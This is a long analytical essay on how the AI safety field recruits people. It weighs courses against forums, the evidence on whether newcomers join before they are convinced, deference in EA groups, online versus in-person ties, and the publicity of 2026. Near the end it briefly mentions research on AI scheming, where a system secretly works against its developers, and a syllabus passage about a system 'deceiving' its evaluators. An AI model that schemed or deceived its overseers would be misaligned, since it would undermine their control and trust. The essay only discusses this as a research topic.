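Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forum has 10,000 readers, a course has 100 participants, and nobody uses both. Twenty people from each become AI safety researchers. In a survey of all forty, half would credit the forum and half the course, so the two would rank equally. But one in five course participants becomes a researcher, compared with one in 500 forum readers, so the course's rate is a hundred times higher.

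| Invented figures | Forum | Course |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 10,000 | 100 |
| Became researchers | 20 | 20 |
| Rate | 0.2% | 20% |
| Would have become researchers anyway | 5 | 18 |
| Extra researchers because of the setting | 15 | 2 |

The 2023 survey also can't show what share of each setting's participants went into AI safety, because it covered only people in the field, not those who took part and did something else. Six people named MATS and 82 named university groups, but MATS had trained only a few small rounds of scholars by then, while EA chapters had been recruiting thousands of students for about a decade. MATS may easily have brought in a larger share of its participants.

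A high rate still wouldn't prove that the course caused anyone to become a researcher. Its organisers choose the 100 participants from people who cared enough to apply, many of whom are already planning a career in the field. In the example, eighteen of the course's twenty researchers would have entered the field without it. The forum is open to anyone, including thousands of people who had never considered the subject, and only five of its twenty researchers would have entered the field without it. The forum therefore added fifteen researchers and the course added two, although the course had a much higher rate.

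The course would come out ahead if the numbers in the fourth row were different. Surveys and alumni lists can't supply those numbers, because they depend on what people would have done if things had gone differently. Asking people directly helps somewhat, but they have to guess, and their answers may be swayed by gratitude to the programme or pride in their own determination. The numbers in that row are probably large for real courses, since about five in six of the people BlueDot counted as successes from its 2022 course had already been in the field or planning to enter it.

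Separating the effects of the two settings is harder still when people used both. Suppose all twenty of the course's researchers had first read about AI risk on the forum and would never have applied otherwise. Closing either the forum or the course might lose some of the same people, so it would make no sense to add the two effects together or ask which setting deserved the credit.

80,000 Hours faces this difficulty when it estimates what BlueDot has achieved. It reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students now work full-time in AI safety, and reasons that even if the courses made each of them only 10% more likely to join the field, that would amount to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. At 1% the same calculation gives about ten careers, and at 50% about 500.

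## Were newcomers persuaded first, or did they join first?

People in AI safety often say they joined the field because an argument persuaded them. They describe reading a book or some essays, accepting the case for worrying about advanced AI, and then looking for others who agreed. Alex Turner, for example, read *Superintelligence* and then sought out researchers.

Some sociologists have found that people in other movements go to a meeting because a friend asks them, and form firm beliefs later, while taking part. A group's agreement is some evidence that its arguments are good if people joined because those arguments convinced them, but members who came to agree after joining may have done so only because they enjoyed the group's company.

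### Activists who began without firm beliefs

In *The Making of Pro-life Activists*, Munson asked why only some Americans who oppose abortion campaign against it. He interviewed people inside and outside the movement in four parts of the country and took life histories from 82 activists.

Many pro-life activists got involved before they opposed abortion, although people might be expected to make up their minds on that subject first. Only 13% of those in the study had approached an organisation on their own because of strong convictions, according to *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of the book. About half had been undecided or had supported abortion rights. Climate Advocacy Lab, which draws lessons from the study for climate campaigners, reports that 23% favoured abortion rights and 20% were undecided at their first event. One woman first went to a legislative hearing because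 a doctor she trusted urged her to. In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson says that many others went to a rally with friends or relatives without really knowing what it was about.

Daniel Cere's review in Commonweal describes how people became anti-abortion activists. It usually began at a turning point, such as a move, a new job, a divorce or a first child, when a person's habits and company were changing. She met a member through ordinary life, went to an event and enjoyed doing things with other people. She worked out what she thought about abortion only after that, and then became fully active. People with strong convictions and settled lives rarely joined. Activists also tended to stay in one branch of the movement, such as lobbying or helping pregnant women, and each branch taught its own reasons for opposing abortion.

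According to Cere, members deliberately make themselves available to newcomers, so their meetings are less accidental than they look. Cere also sees an invitation to a first event as an invitation to become a certain kind of person, and compares this to religious conversion. Cere thinks Munson underrated both points.

Munson's 82 activists also don't include people who went to one rally, remained unconvinced and never returned, so the study shows that many activists took part before they believed, but not how often taking part produces belief. The activists were recalling opinions they had held years before, and a movement that values converts may encourage its members to remember a sharper change than they went through. People in AI safety probably have the opposite bias, because they admire those who follow arguments and may prefer to remember being persuaded.

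### A convert at Columbia

Banerjee's account in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) closely resembles one of Munson's life histories. In his first year at Columbia University, he heard a rumour that the EA chapter was a cult. A friend taking its introductory fellowship shared what he had learned each week, and in the spring Banerjee enrolled too. He loved the ideas and the company. Three months after getting involved, he went to a conference in San Francisco, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then to a retreat.

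At the retreat, people spoke confidently about subjects he knew nothing about, and he nodded. After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But nearly everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. He also called himself a longtermist, someone who thinks that protecting people in the far future should be a priority. He was already the chapter's president when, after several months and a second reading of some critics of EA, he decided that he had been "duped".

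Banerjee thought retreats weaken people's resistance to unfamiliar claims because participants have no time to look up counterarguments, are guests among people they want to impress, and go home with a high opinion of whatever the cleverest people believed. Afterwards, he found that people rewarded him for saying he cared about AI safety without asking why, but expected him to explain himself when he stopped.

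His own evidence is mixed. When he ran a retreat for beginners from four universities, he didn't convince any of them to take EA seriously. He also suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, because the people who became most involved already had views close to EA's.

A group can also come to agree because of whom its organisers encourage. In the last week of a fellowship that Banerjee led, he asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences and workshops, and didn't follow up with the other three. If a chapter does this every term, after a few years nearly all its committed members will care about AI safety, even if nobody has changed their mind.

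Replies to *University EA Groups Need Fixing* were divided. Someone who had helped restart a chapter elsewhere had left for similar reasons, and believed pretending to prioritise AI safety would have brought funding. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of these problems, but that chapter ran practical projects and no introductory fellowship. Another reader pointed out that two people out of five is weak evidence of groupthink. A few recalled experienced members pressing them for their reasons, and one commenter thought student leaders were more likely to let weak reasoning pass.

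William MacAskill wrote that he too had felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own opinions was that they might have been very different if he had been around other people. He added that a local group can easily count the AI safety researchers it has produced, but not the people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

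### A member who stayed unconvinced

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen also joined before she was persuaded. As she recounts in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she had a master's degree in computer science and had just started work as an AI developer when a friend revived her university's EA club in 2018. She went because she wanted a reason to keep seeing her university friends. At the time, she thought people who feared AI did not understand that it was only statistics and programming.

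Over the next four years she became one of the main volunteers in EA Finland. On Munson's account, her beliefs should have followed, but she found reasons to put off the question. She told people that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't clever enough to work on it, and then that other threats were more likely. Reading *Superintelligence* in 2021 made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about machines built by aliens in other universes. She preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and then took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

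During the course she noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting, as if the others had missed something. She had been taking part as what she called "me but AI safety compatible", a version of herself who used the right terms, cited the right texts and spoke of what "we" should do. New arguments changed only what this version thought, although anyone watching the discussions might have believed she was persuaded.

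One woman who already belonged to the movement had reasons to fear either answer to the question of whether AI risk was real. If it was, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave. Eventually she asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped thinking about it. They said yes, as long as she didn't actively work against AI safety.

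Hyvärinen also asked believers what they had read before they were convinced. Her friends most often said they had started reading because they had always known the subject was important. But three people on the course who had worked in machine learning before they came to AI safety all named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the same book can persuade one specialist and put off another, and that many readers were already inclined to agree.

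The reading persuaded her of one step in the argument for AI risk, but not that AI risk was a priority. She had once half accepted a claim, made in her university's most popular online course, that a very intelligent machine would naturally understand what people really wanted. By 2022 she could explain why that did not follow.

### What people believed, and when

A newcomer could be persuaded that very capable AI is possible, that it could be catastrophic, that it matters more than other problems, or that they should work on it themselves. Banerjee liked EA's ideas before he had any view on AI, and came to prioritise AI among people who already did. The Harvard student Adam had feared superintelligent machines since childhood, but he went to work on the problem only after joining the campus group and making friends there.

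Munson's sequence is therefore most likely in EA chapters, where a student who came to discuss charity may hear about AI from people she already likes. It fits blogs less well, because a reader can accept an argument without knowing anyone who wrote or recommended it. It also fits specialised courses and workshops poorly, because most of the AI safety workers whom BlueDot and CFAR counted as successes already knew about the risk when they arrived. But someone who is already convinced when she applies for a course may have been persuaded earlier in an EA chapter.

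### When it is reasonable to take someone's word

Deferring means adopting a view because people one trusts hold it. Everyone does this, and Banerjee accepted that nobody could work out every question about which problems matter most. But he complained that EA prided itself on reasoning through these questions, so members were reluctant to admit that they had adopted someone else's conclusion.

Demanding independent views from beginners can also do harm. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls hearing when he entered the field that he needed an "inside view", meaning beliefs he had reasoned out for himself. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up. A student can learn to run a useful experiment while relying on a supervisor's opinion of why it matters, just as a junior doctor can prescribe drugs without having read the trials.

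A beginner can reasonably defer to people who know more than she does and who reached their views separately, as long as she remembers that she is relying on them. She goes wrong when she counts the same opinion several times. If nine of a group's ten members took their view from the tenth, a newcomer who defers to all ten is relying on one person's judgement, and she becomes the eleventh person to hold that view.

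One member of the Finnish group took AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who worked in AI, didn't seem to think it important. At the time, Hyvärinen had doubts but no settled view, and she was avoiding the question.

A group that works like this has trouble correcting itself. The members most likely to notice an error are those who doubt the shared view, and they may keep quiet, as Hyvärinen did on the course, or leave, as Banerjee did. The people who remain then hear fewer objections and become more confident, although they have learned nothing new.

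Banerjee thought something had probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI finished a fellowship believing AI safety was the top priority. A commenter asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can put climate change first. Banerjee had said that mainstream causes deserve more initial trust, but the commenter replied that this was just deferring to society at large, whose way of choosing causes was not very reliable either.

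I think the commenter was right about the rule, but the two cases differ in what the beginner can rely on.

Thousands of climate scientists in many countries have checked one another's measurements, but experts on AI disagree widely about whether it threatens human survival, including within EA. MacAskill wrote that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre close to the movement, were sceptical of the risk.

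Defenders of the chapters replied that beginners in every field learn partly on trust. One wrote that undergraduates new to these questions aren't ready to do original work on them, that they should judge the arguments others have made, and that it is no surprise if most end up with the most popular view. Chemistry students, for example, believe in electrons long before they can defend the belief. But they can test much of what they learn in a laboratory, and their department won't ask them to change careers after eight weeks. Trust is riskier when experts disagree and beginners may soon act on what they have heard.

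### What organisers changed

The head of CEA's university groups team said her staff already tested prospective organisers by presenting them with several counterarguments. The most common reason for refusing support was that applicants agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them. The team told these applicants to study the arguments and apply again. It still accepted some people who didn't understand an important argument, as long as they knew they didn't.

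She defended retreats, which give people time to think about large decisions and let them meet others who have acted on the same ideas. But she wanted participants to have other friends at home who could push back. A former CFAR worker said that its workshops also used an intense atmosphere to open people's minds, but only to teach ways of thinking. The worker had never heard staff there discuss applying these techniques to AI safety, although many were extremely worried about threats to human survival. CFAR's programmes devoted to AI did combine the techniques with AI safety.

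Other suggestions were about the courses. Facilitators could act like philosophy lecturers, who make sure students understand both sides, and could ask everyone for the strongest objection to what they had just said. One person proposed pairing each reading with one that argues the opposite, but expected this to be a lot of work. Another commenter wanted fellows to see survey data on what EA's members believe. A member of CEA's online courses team was interested in adding the survey data and material on deference, but guessed that much of the problem came from how people treated one another and that a new reading list wouldn't solve it.

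Assigning objections is probably still worthwhile, but students may read a critic in week six mainly to learn the standard reply. An unconvinced participant is harder to dismiss than an assigned critic. Hyvärinen complained that the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus described a system as having learned to "deceive" its human evaluators, when the evaluators had only misjudged its behaviour. Richard Ngo, who designed the course, rewrote the passage. He also told her that her unusually high standards were probably a large part of why she was unconvinced.

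MacAskill mainly proposed that AI safety have its own movement, which would leave EA free to ask how to do the most good without always giving the same answer. Separate campus groups were already spreading. They avoid one of Banerjee's complaints because people don't join them expecting an open discussion of which cause matters most. MIT AI Alignment, for example, lists threat models and evidence for misalignment among the topics of its spring 2026 course. But one person warned in reply that separation could make both sides less diverse, since people who disagree about AI would meet less often. AI safety groups also have fewer members with a reason to ask whether AI is the right problem.

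### Telling the two accounts apart

People's memories can't settle the order of events, so researchers would have to record beliefs as they change. The two accounts predict different results.

| What to record | If persuasion comes first | If joining comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Views on AI at the first meeting | Already firm in most of those who stay | Vague in many of those who stay |
| When views change | After reading, even for people who know nobody in the group | After making friends in the group |
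| Views in groups with the same readings | Similar across groups | Close to those of each group's leaders |
| Views after losing touch with the group | Mostly unchanged | Weaker |

A few studies have recorded beliefs before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the 89 attendees whose answers could be matched gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe loss of human control if development continued unimpeded. The surveys were anonymous, which should make people like Hyvärinen less likely to say what others in the room expect. But people who attend a talk on a book with that title aren't typical students, and answers given on the same evening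 can't show whether a change lasts.

Surveys can also test arguments on people who aren't joining a group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, some of them safety researchers, on how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views. A similar survey of first-year students who had not yet met any campus group would show how many of them the arguments alone can persuade.

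The student group at the University of British Columbia came closest to testing whether people were persuaded before or after joining. It asked participants about their career plans at the first and last sessions, but some dropped out in between, so the answers can't show whether anyone changed their mind. A better study would give each participant a private code, ask the same questions before the first meeting, at the end and a year later, and follow up with those who had stopped coming.

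A large provider such as BlueDot could go further, since it already assigns participants to groups. It could assign them at random to facilitators with different opinions of the risk, all using the same readings. If participants' views at the end depended on which group they had been in, social influence would explain some of the persuasion. If they didn't, the readings or the participants' earlier beliefs would be the likelier cause. To distinguish between those two causes, BlueDot could give some applicants the readings at once and ask others to wait a few months, then compare the two groups' views before the second group began.

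## Can a forum or a video call replace meeting in person?

Frickel and Gross took their examples of recruiting grounds from academic life, where people see one another most days. AI safety recruited mainly through settings that last a weekend, meet once a week or have no meeting place. These settings may serve some of an academic department's functions well and others badly.

### Six settings side by side

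Nobody has measured these settings on a common scale, so the ratings below are rough judgements of how well each performs the five functions of a recruitment site for a typical newcomer.

| Setting | Exposure | Persuasion | Personal ties | Training | Job or credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Campus group | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Weak |
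| Course by video | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Workshop | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Mentored project | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| University department | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Anyone with a browser can come across a forum. A campus group reaches only students at one university, but many of them would never have looked for the subject. Courses, workshops and mentored projects choose from people who apply, and most applicants have already heard of AI risk. University departments rate poorly on exposure because hardly anyone in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first came across the ideas in a university class. This may change as more universities teach the subject.

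The persuasion ratings are the least certain. Many people in the field say that a book or some essays convinced them before they had met anyone else in it, but nobody counts the readers who weren't convinced. Groups and courses change some people's views, but organisers can rarely tell whether members became more convinced or the unconvinced ones dropped out. Until recently, few professors argued that advanced AI was dangerous, so departments can't have persuaded many students. Mentors mostly supervise people who already agree with them.

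Campus groups, which meet weekly for months, and workshops, which last three days, are both good at creating personal ties. Organisers can also influence who gets to know whom. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) reports on scientific conferences where organisers decided who would interact. Participants assigned to interact more had over eight times the odds of starting a new collaboration. Because they didn't choose their partners, the result can't simply reflect like-minded people seeking each other out. Workshop organisers who schedule hours of one-to-one conversation probably benefit from the same effect, though the study measured new collaborations, which are a smaller step than changing careers.

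Most forum readers never write to another reader, let alone meet one, so the forum gets a weak rating for ties, though regular commenters would deserve a higher one. A mentored project usually creates one close relationship, with the mentor. It teaches research better than anything else on the list except a department, but the mentor's reference helps mainly inside the field. Workshops are too short to teach much, but they get a moderate rating in the last column because participants meet people who hire and give grants.

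Only the department rates strong in more than one column, but its weak ratings are a problem for the theory, which, according to the notes in *R5*, treats the department as the unit that reproduces a movement's identity and culture. Departments work as recruiting grounds for a movement that already has members on the staff, and AI safety had almost none. The note-taker also wondered whether departments were still so important.

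### Can people come to trust each other online?

When activists were still getting used to email, sociologists were already asking whether movements could form online. Mario Diani, who studies the networks behind social movements, thought that computers would help existing groups mobilise their members but doubted that they could create new bonds. *New Media, new movements* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2002), an article on the protests against globalisation, cites his argument that people who interact only over the internet usually lack the trust that permanent relationships require. It also cites exploratory research by Etzioni and Etzioni, who recommended combining online and in-person contact. People who have met at a protest and share some values can maintain or even strengthen their bond online afterwards.

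Organisers of the European Social Forum, a series of large activist gatherings in the 2000s, had a similar experience. Their email lists brought more people into the planning meetings, but trust and shared opinions developed mostly at the meetings.

Caren, Jowers and Gaby (2012), in *A Social Movement Online Community*, studied Stormfront, the largest online community of white nationalists. Its politics have nothing in common with AI safety, but few other movement forums have left such a long record. They define a social movement online community as a sustained network of people who maintain overlapping goals and identities tied to a movement, and who are connected by "quasi-public online discussions". They analysed 6,868,674 posts from September 2001 to August 2010, or about 2,000 a day, and looked at how long users stayed and how this related to their first post. They concluded that such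 communities have some characteristics of their own but share many others with communities that meet offline.

LessWrong fits their definition because people have argued there under the same names for years, many of them think of themselves as rationalists, and anyone can read the arguments.

*From Echo Chambers to Digital Campfires* covers more than 20 years of the same white nationalist forum, with 10,172,069 posts by 354,574 users. It draws on Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist whose ideas Collins also used, and compares the forum to a campfire, where members keep returning to talk about shared experiences and work out a common view of the world. If the comparison holds, people can carry out something like Collins's rituals without being in the same room. Users averaged about 29 posts, but on most forums a small minority writes most of the posts, so the comparison probably fits the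 regulars much better than the typical user.

Some people also need an online community more than others. In interviews with eleven Dutch members of Stormfront, those who felt stigmatised in everyday life described it as a refuge and a community, while the others showed no such attachment. A programmer whose colleagues laugh at her fears about superintelligence may likewise value LessWrong more than someone in Berkeley whose friends share those fears. If so, forums may become less important to newcomers as worry about AI becomes respectable.

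Researchers who study only a forum's posts may also credit the forum with loyalty that members built elsewhere. *Cyberculture and the Endurance of White Power Activism*, which draws on fieldwork and documents, describes activists' online and real-world spaces as intertwined. Activists found companionship and a sense of belonging online, and used the same websites to coordinate in-person activities.

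### Centola's health forum

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested whether people are more likely to adopt a behaviour when they hear about it from several contacts. One exposure can be enough to pass on a disease or a piece of news. These spread fastest through "long ties", the acquaintances who connect otherwise separate circles, because such ties reach people who haven't already been exposed. Behaviour may spread differently. If people want to see several others do something before they try it, it should spread better where a person's contacts also know one another.

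Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites. Each made an anonymous profile and was given a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies". Participants couldn't contact their buddies or find out who they were. They received an email whenever a buddy registered for a new forum about health resources, and could then register too. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so all the encouragement came from buddies.

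Centola randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered network, a person's buddies were often also one another's buddies, so someone who had heard from one of them was likely to hear from others. In the random network, people had just as many buddies, but few of those buddies were connected to one another. In each network, one randomly chosen person sent the first invitations. Centola ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks, with 98 to 144 people in each network.

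| | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Share who registered, on average | 53.77% | 38.26% |
| Average speed of spread (thousandths of a person per second) | 0.2820 | 0.0643 |

Registration reached more people in the clustered networks and spread more than four times as fast. A second email made a person significantly more likely to register, while a third had a smaller effect. Further emails made no measurable difference, perhaps because few people received that many. People who had heard from several buddies also used the forum more. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two emails and 40% after three.

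The comparison between networks is strong evidence because people were assigned to them at random. The figures on return visits are harder to interpret. People who waited for a second or third email probably registered later, when other members had added more to the forum, so the forum may simply have been more interesting.

Centola's experiment took place online among strangers, which shows that people can reinforce one another's choices without meeting. But the choice was whether to register for a website, which takes a minute. Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for a difficult change, such as a diet, and thought that real friendships would strengthen the effect. The experiment had no group that met in person, so it can't show whether an email from a buddy works as well as an in-person conversation.

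The results suggest that a widely shared post about AI safety will recruit fewer people than the size of its audience implies, because most readers see it once and know nobody else who took it seriously. A reader whose classmate, discussion group and favourite blogger all worry about AI is more like someone in the clustered network. A forum can put its regulars in that position, and so can a video course whose participants stay in touch. A campus group probably does this more easily, because its members already share classes, housing and friends.

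### What a video call leaves out

Participants in a video course can see and hear one another, unlike Centola's buddies, but psychologists disagree about how much is lost compared with meeting in person. Some theories predict that people will feel less close and understand one another less well, because a screen hides much of their body language. Others predict that people will adapt, or even find it easier to make a good impression. *A dataset on the experimental study of online and offline communication* describes both views and calls the experimental findings fragmented.

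In *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, participants who met in person had the strongest sense of being together, and those on video had the weakest. This fits Collins's view of physical presence, but how a conversation feels is only partial evidence of whether two people will trust each other six months later.

*Report on the Future of Conferences* (2023) rates meeting in person much better than meeting online for networking, solving problems together and having fun, and online meetings much better for learning cheaply. These are its authors' own ratings, which they describe as subjective. The report gives both the same score for recruiting, but it lists recruiting among the aims of organisations that take part in conferences, so it probably means finding staff. An employer can learn a good deal about a candidate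 from a talk and a call, but a student deciding whether to give up a career in medicine may need to learn more than that about the people she would be joining.

### Three ways to read the evidence

It is unclear whether online settings can fully replace meeting in person, because no study of AI safety has checked whether equally convinced people enter the field as often without meeting anyone in person. The evidence for online settings includes Stormfront, a forum that kept users posting for two decades, and SPAR, which trains hundreds of people at a time who mostly work with their mentors remotely. However, the forum research shows only that people will stay in an online community, which is much easier than changing career. Nate Soares's LessWrong posts caught MIRI's attention, but he still attended one of its workshops before it hired him.

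A more cautious reading is that online settings widen the pool and in-person settings then recruit from it. Diani's argument fits this reading, as do the accounts of many people in the field who read a book or a blog and moved into the field years later, after meeting researchers. So does Kairos's high opinion of workshops for people who already know about AI safety. But part of this pattern may exist because funders and employers attend workshops, so ambitious people go there to meet them. If organisations hired entirely through written work and video interviews, workshops might lose much of their apparent advantage.

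Even if this reading is right, how many people have already heard of the problem matters as much as whether they meet in person. A workshop can't persuade someone to change career if she has never heard of the problem, and university departments weren't telling people about it.

The theory could also change to count any sustained contact, whatever the medium. Muehlhauser's summary of Frickel and Gross refers to "local sites", and this change would remove the word "local". Five people who talk by video every week for two months would then count as a micromobilization context, as would a comment section if the same people kept returning to it, but a lecture hall full of strangers would not. Centola's results support this up to a point, since his participants influenced one another only through repeated contact.

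Workshops are hard to fit into this interpretation. Three days isn't sustained contact by the usual definition, but participants spend more time together than people on a video course do in two months. The theory doesn't distinguish between the effects of contact over many weeks, many hours together and physical presence, because academics in a department get all three.

The answer seems to depend on what the contact is for. Online writing has been better than university departments at exposing people to AI safety, and remote mentoring seems able to teach research, at least to people who already have the technical background. The evidence that people need to meet in person before they commit is weaker, and consists mostly of studies of other movements and the opinions of people who run events.

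### The publicity of 2026

In 2026, news about AI risk reached far more people than any blog or student group had. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X warning that AI could end humanity. The post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Coxon said in the same interview that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. This probably made him more credible to people who couldn't judge his technical opinion. The headline of the next issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) said his resignation had pushed AI risk "into the Public Eye".

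By then, SPAR's applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos published these figures before Coxon resigned, so his resignation didn't contribute to the increase. Earlier news, including the Hugging Face incident, seems to have prompted people to do something that takes more effort than sharing a post, much as moral shocks did in Jasper and Poulsen's study. But the announcement didn't say how many applicants already belonged to a campus group or had a friend in the field. Many may have heard the news among people who already took the subject seriously, and Centola's results suggest that they would then respond more strongly.

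Interest was also growing before these events. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had increased about twentyfold in three years. At that average pace, SPAR's 2,400 applications would have grown to about 4,000 in six months, so the existing trend might explain two fifths of the increase. This is a rough guide because the two programmes differ. Chatbots have also made applications quicker to write, which may help explain why weak ones increased fastest.

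Organisers responded by adding in-person events. Kairos said it had so many highly qualified applicants that it had to hold events much more often, and it planned six workshops with about 180 places in total. Organisers thus treated publicity as a way to attract applicants and workshops as the place to recruit from among them.

Their response shows what they believed, but it is weak evidence that they were right. Kairos also had other reasons to expand. It had changed its strategy in February, after deciding that the field needed more generalists and that it could raise more money. The workshops began in June, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Kairos also enlarged its remote programme, SPAR, at the same time, and expected it to accept about three times as many people as all six workshops could hold. Kairos would not have expanded SPAR so much if it thought that only meeting in person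 worked.

Even so, SPAR had room for only about one applicant in ten. Online programmes are cheaper to enlarge than workshops, but each project still needs a mentor with free time. A post can reach another million readers at no extra cost, but workshops and mentoring programmes can't grow that way. If the field recruits only slightly more people in 2027 than in 2026, a shortage of places might be the reason, even if in-person contact isn't necessary.

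The news also gave people already in the field a reason to get together. In October a reporter for Marketplace went to a picnic in San Francisco to discuss recent calls to slow AI down. Dony Christie, a community organiser in AI safety, had chosen a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI in the hope that their employees might "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came during the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. On one blanket, a researcher who considered safety an engineering problem disagreed with a protester who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI.

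One of the picnickers, Matthew Khoriaty, had recently turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 to take a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, for a third of that. The reporter doesn't explain what changed his mind. Everyone interviewed already felt the matter was urgent, so the picnic is better evidence that worried people like to meet than that such gatherings persuade newcomers.

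### The case against building outside universities

Recruiting mainly through personal ties helps a small field grow quickly, but outsiders can find it hard to get in or be heard. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a person he already knew was much easier to take on, because he had to vet "a random person from the internet".

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They usually answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first answer worries critics most, because a researcher's colleagues are the least likely to find a mistake that the whole group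 shares.

The critics' main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Some language-processing researchers complain that the field's new trainees ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks has called enthusiasm for the field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts half a century ago to teach language to apes. They thought a tight-knit community that expects dangerous AI could easily read too much into its results, as they believe the ape researchers did. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

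These complaints are reasonable, but they don't measure how often safety researchers duplicate work or how their error rate compares with other fields'. Transformer also mentions that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of its interpretability work, so at least one leading group was willing to abandon a popular approach. The magazine is not quite an outsider, since its main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

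The best argument for building the field outside universities is that universities didn't want the subject. Krueger said most academics had considered it "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who wanted to do a doctorate on AI safety in 2012 would have found it very hard to find a supervisor, and would usually have had to take an unconventional route or choose a different subject.

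Speed was another reason. The quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer reviewers in computer science are also unpaid and overworked, and some pass the job to ChatGPT. Nonprofits could work faster than universities and publish more freely than AI companies. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff there searching papers for anything unflattering.

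Moving the field into university departments wouldn't necessarily have protected it from fashion either. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics were also taking up mechanistic interpretability, partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

The argument from rejection is weaker now, though. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, with no shortage of students. According to *R5*, the theory holds that a movement can succeed only if its members eventually win secure academic posts, and that its two fundamental resources are money and opportunities to publish. AI safety got its money from a few donors and published on its own forums, so it could grow without professors. For the same reason, academics who disagreed had little influence over what the field funded or read.

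Researchers outside universities also gave up some public trust. Most American adults are confident that scientists will act in the public's interest, according to a Pew survey cited by Transformer. People who first read about AI risk in 2026 may not extend that confidence to someone who publishes on a forum, even if the work is good.

Much of the insularity, however, comes from members living and working so closely together. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders, researchers and company employees share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Academic couples and colleagues can be just as close, but they are spread over far more cities and disciplines. Video courses are also run outside universities, but someone in Nigeria can join one on much the same terms as someone in California.

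If organisers are right that people commit after meeting in person, where they hold events will strongly affect who joins the field and whom newcomers hear from. More workshops could bring in committed people faster but also make the field more inward-looking. Organisers could reduce that risk by holding some workshops far from the existing hubs and inviting academics who disagree with them.
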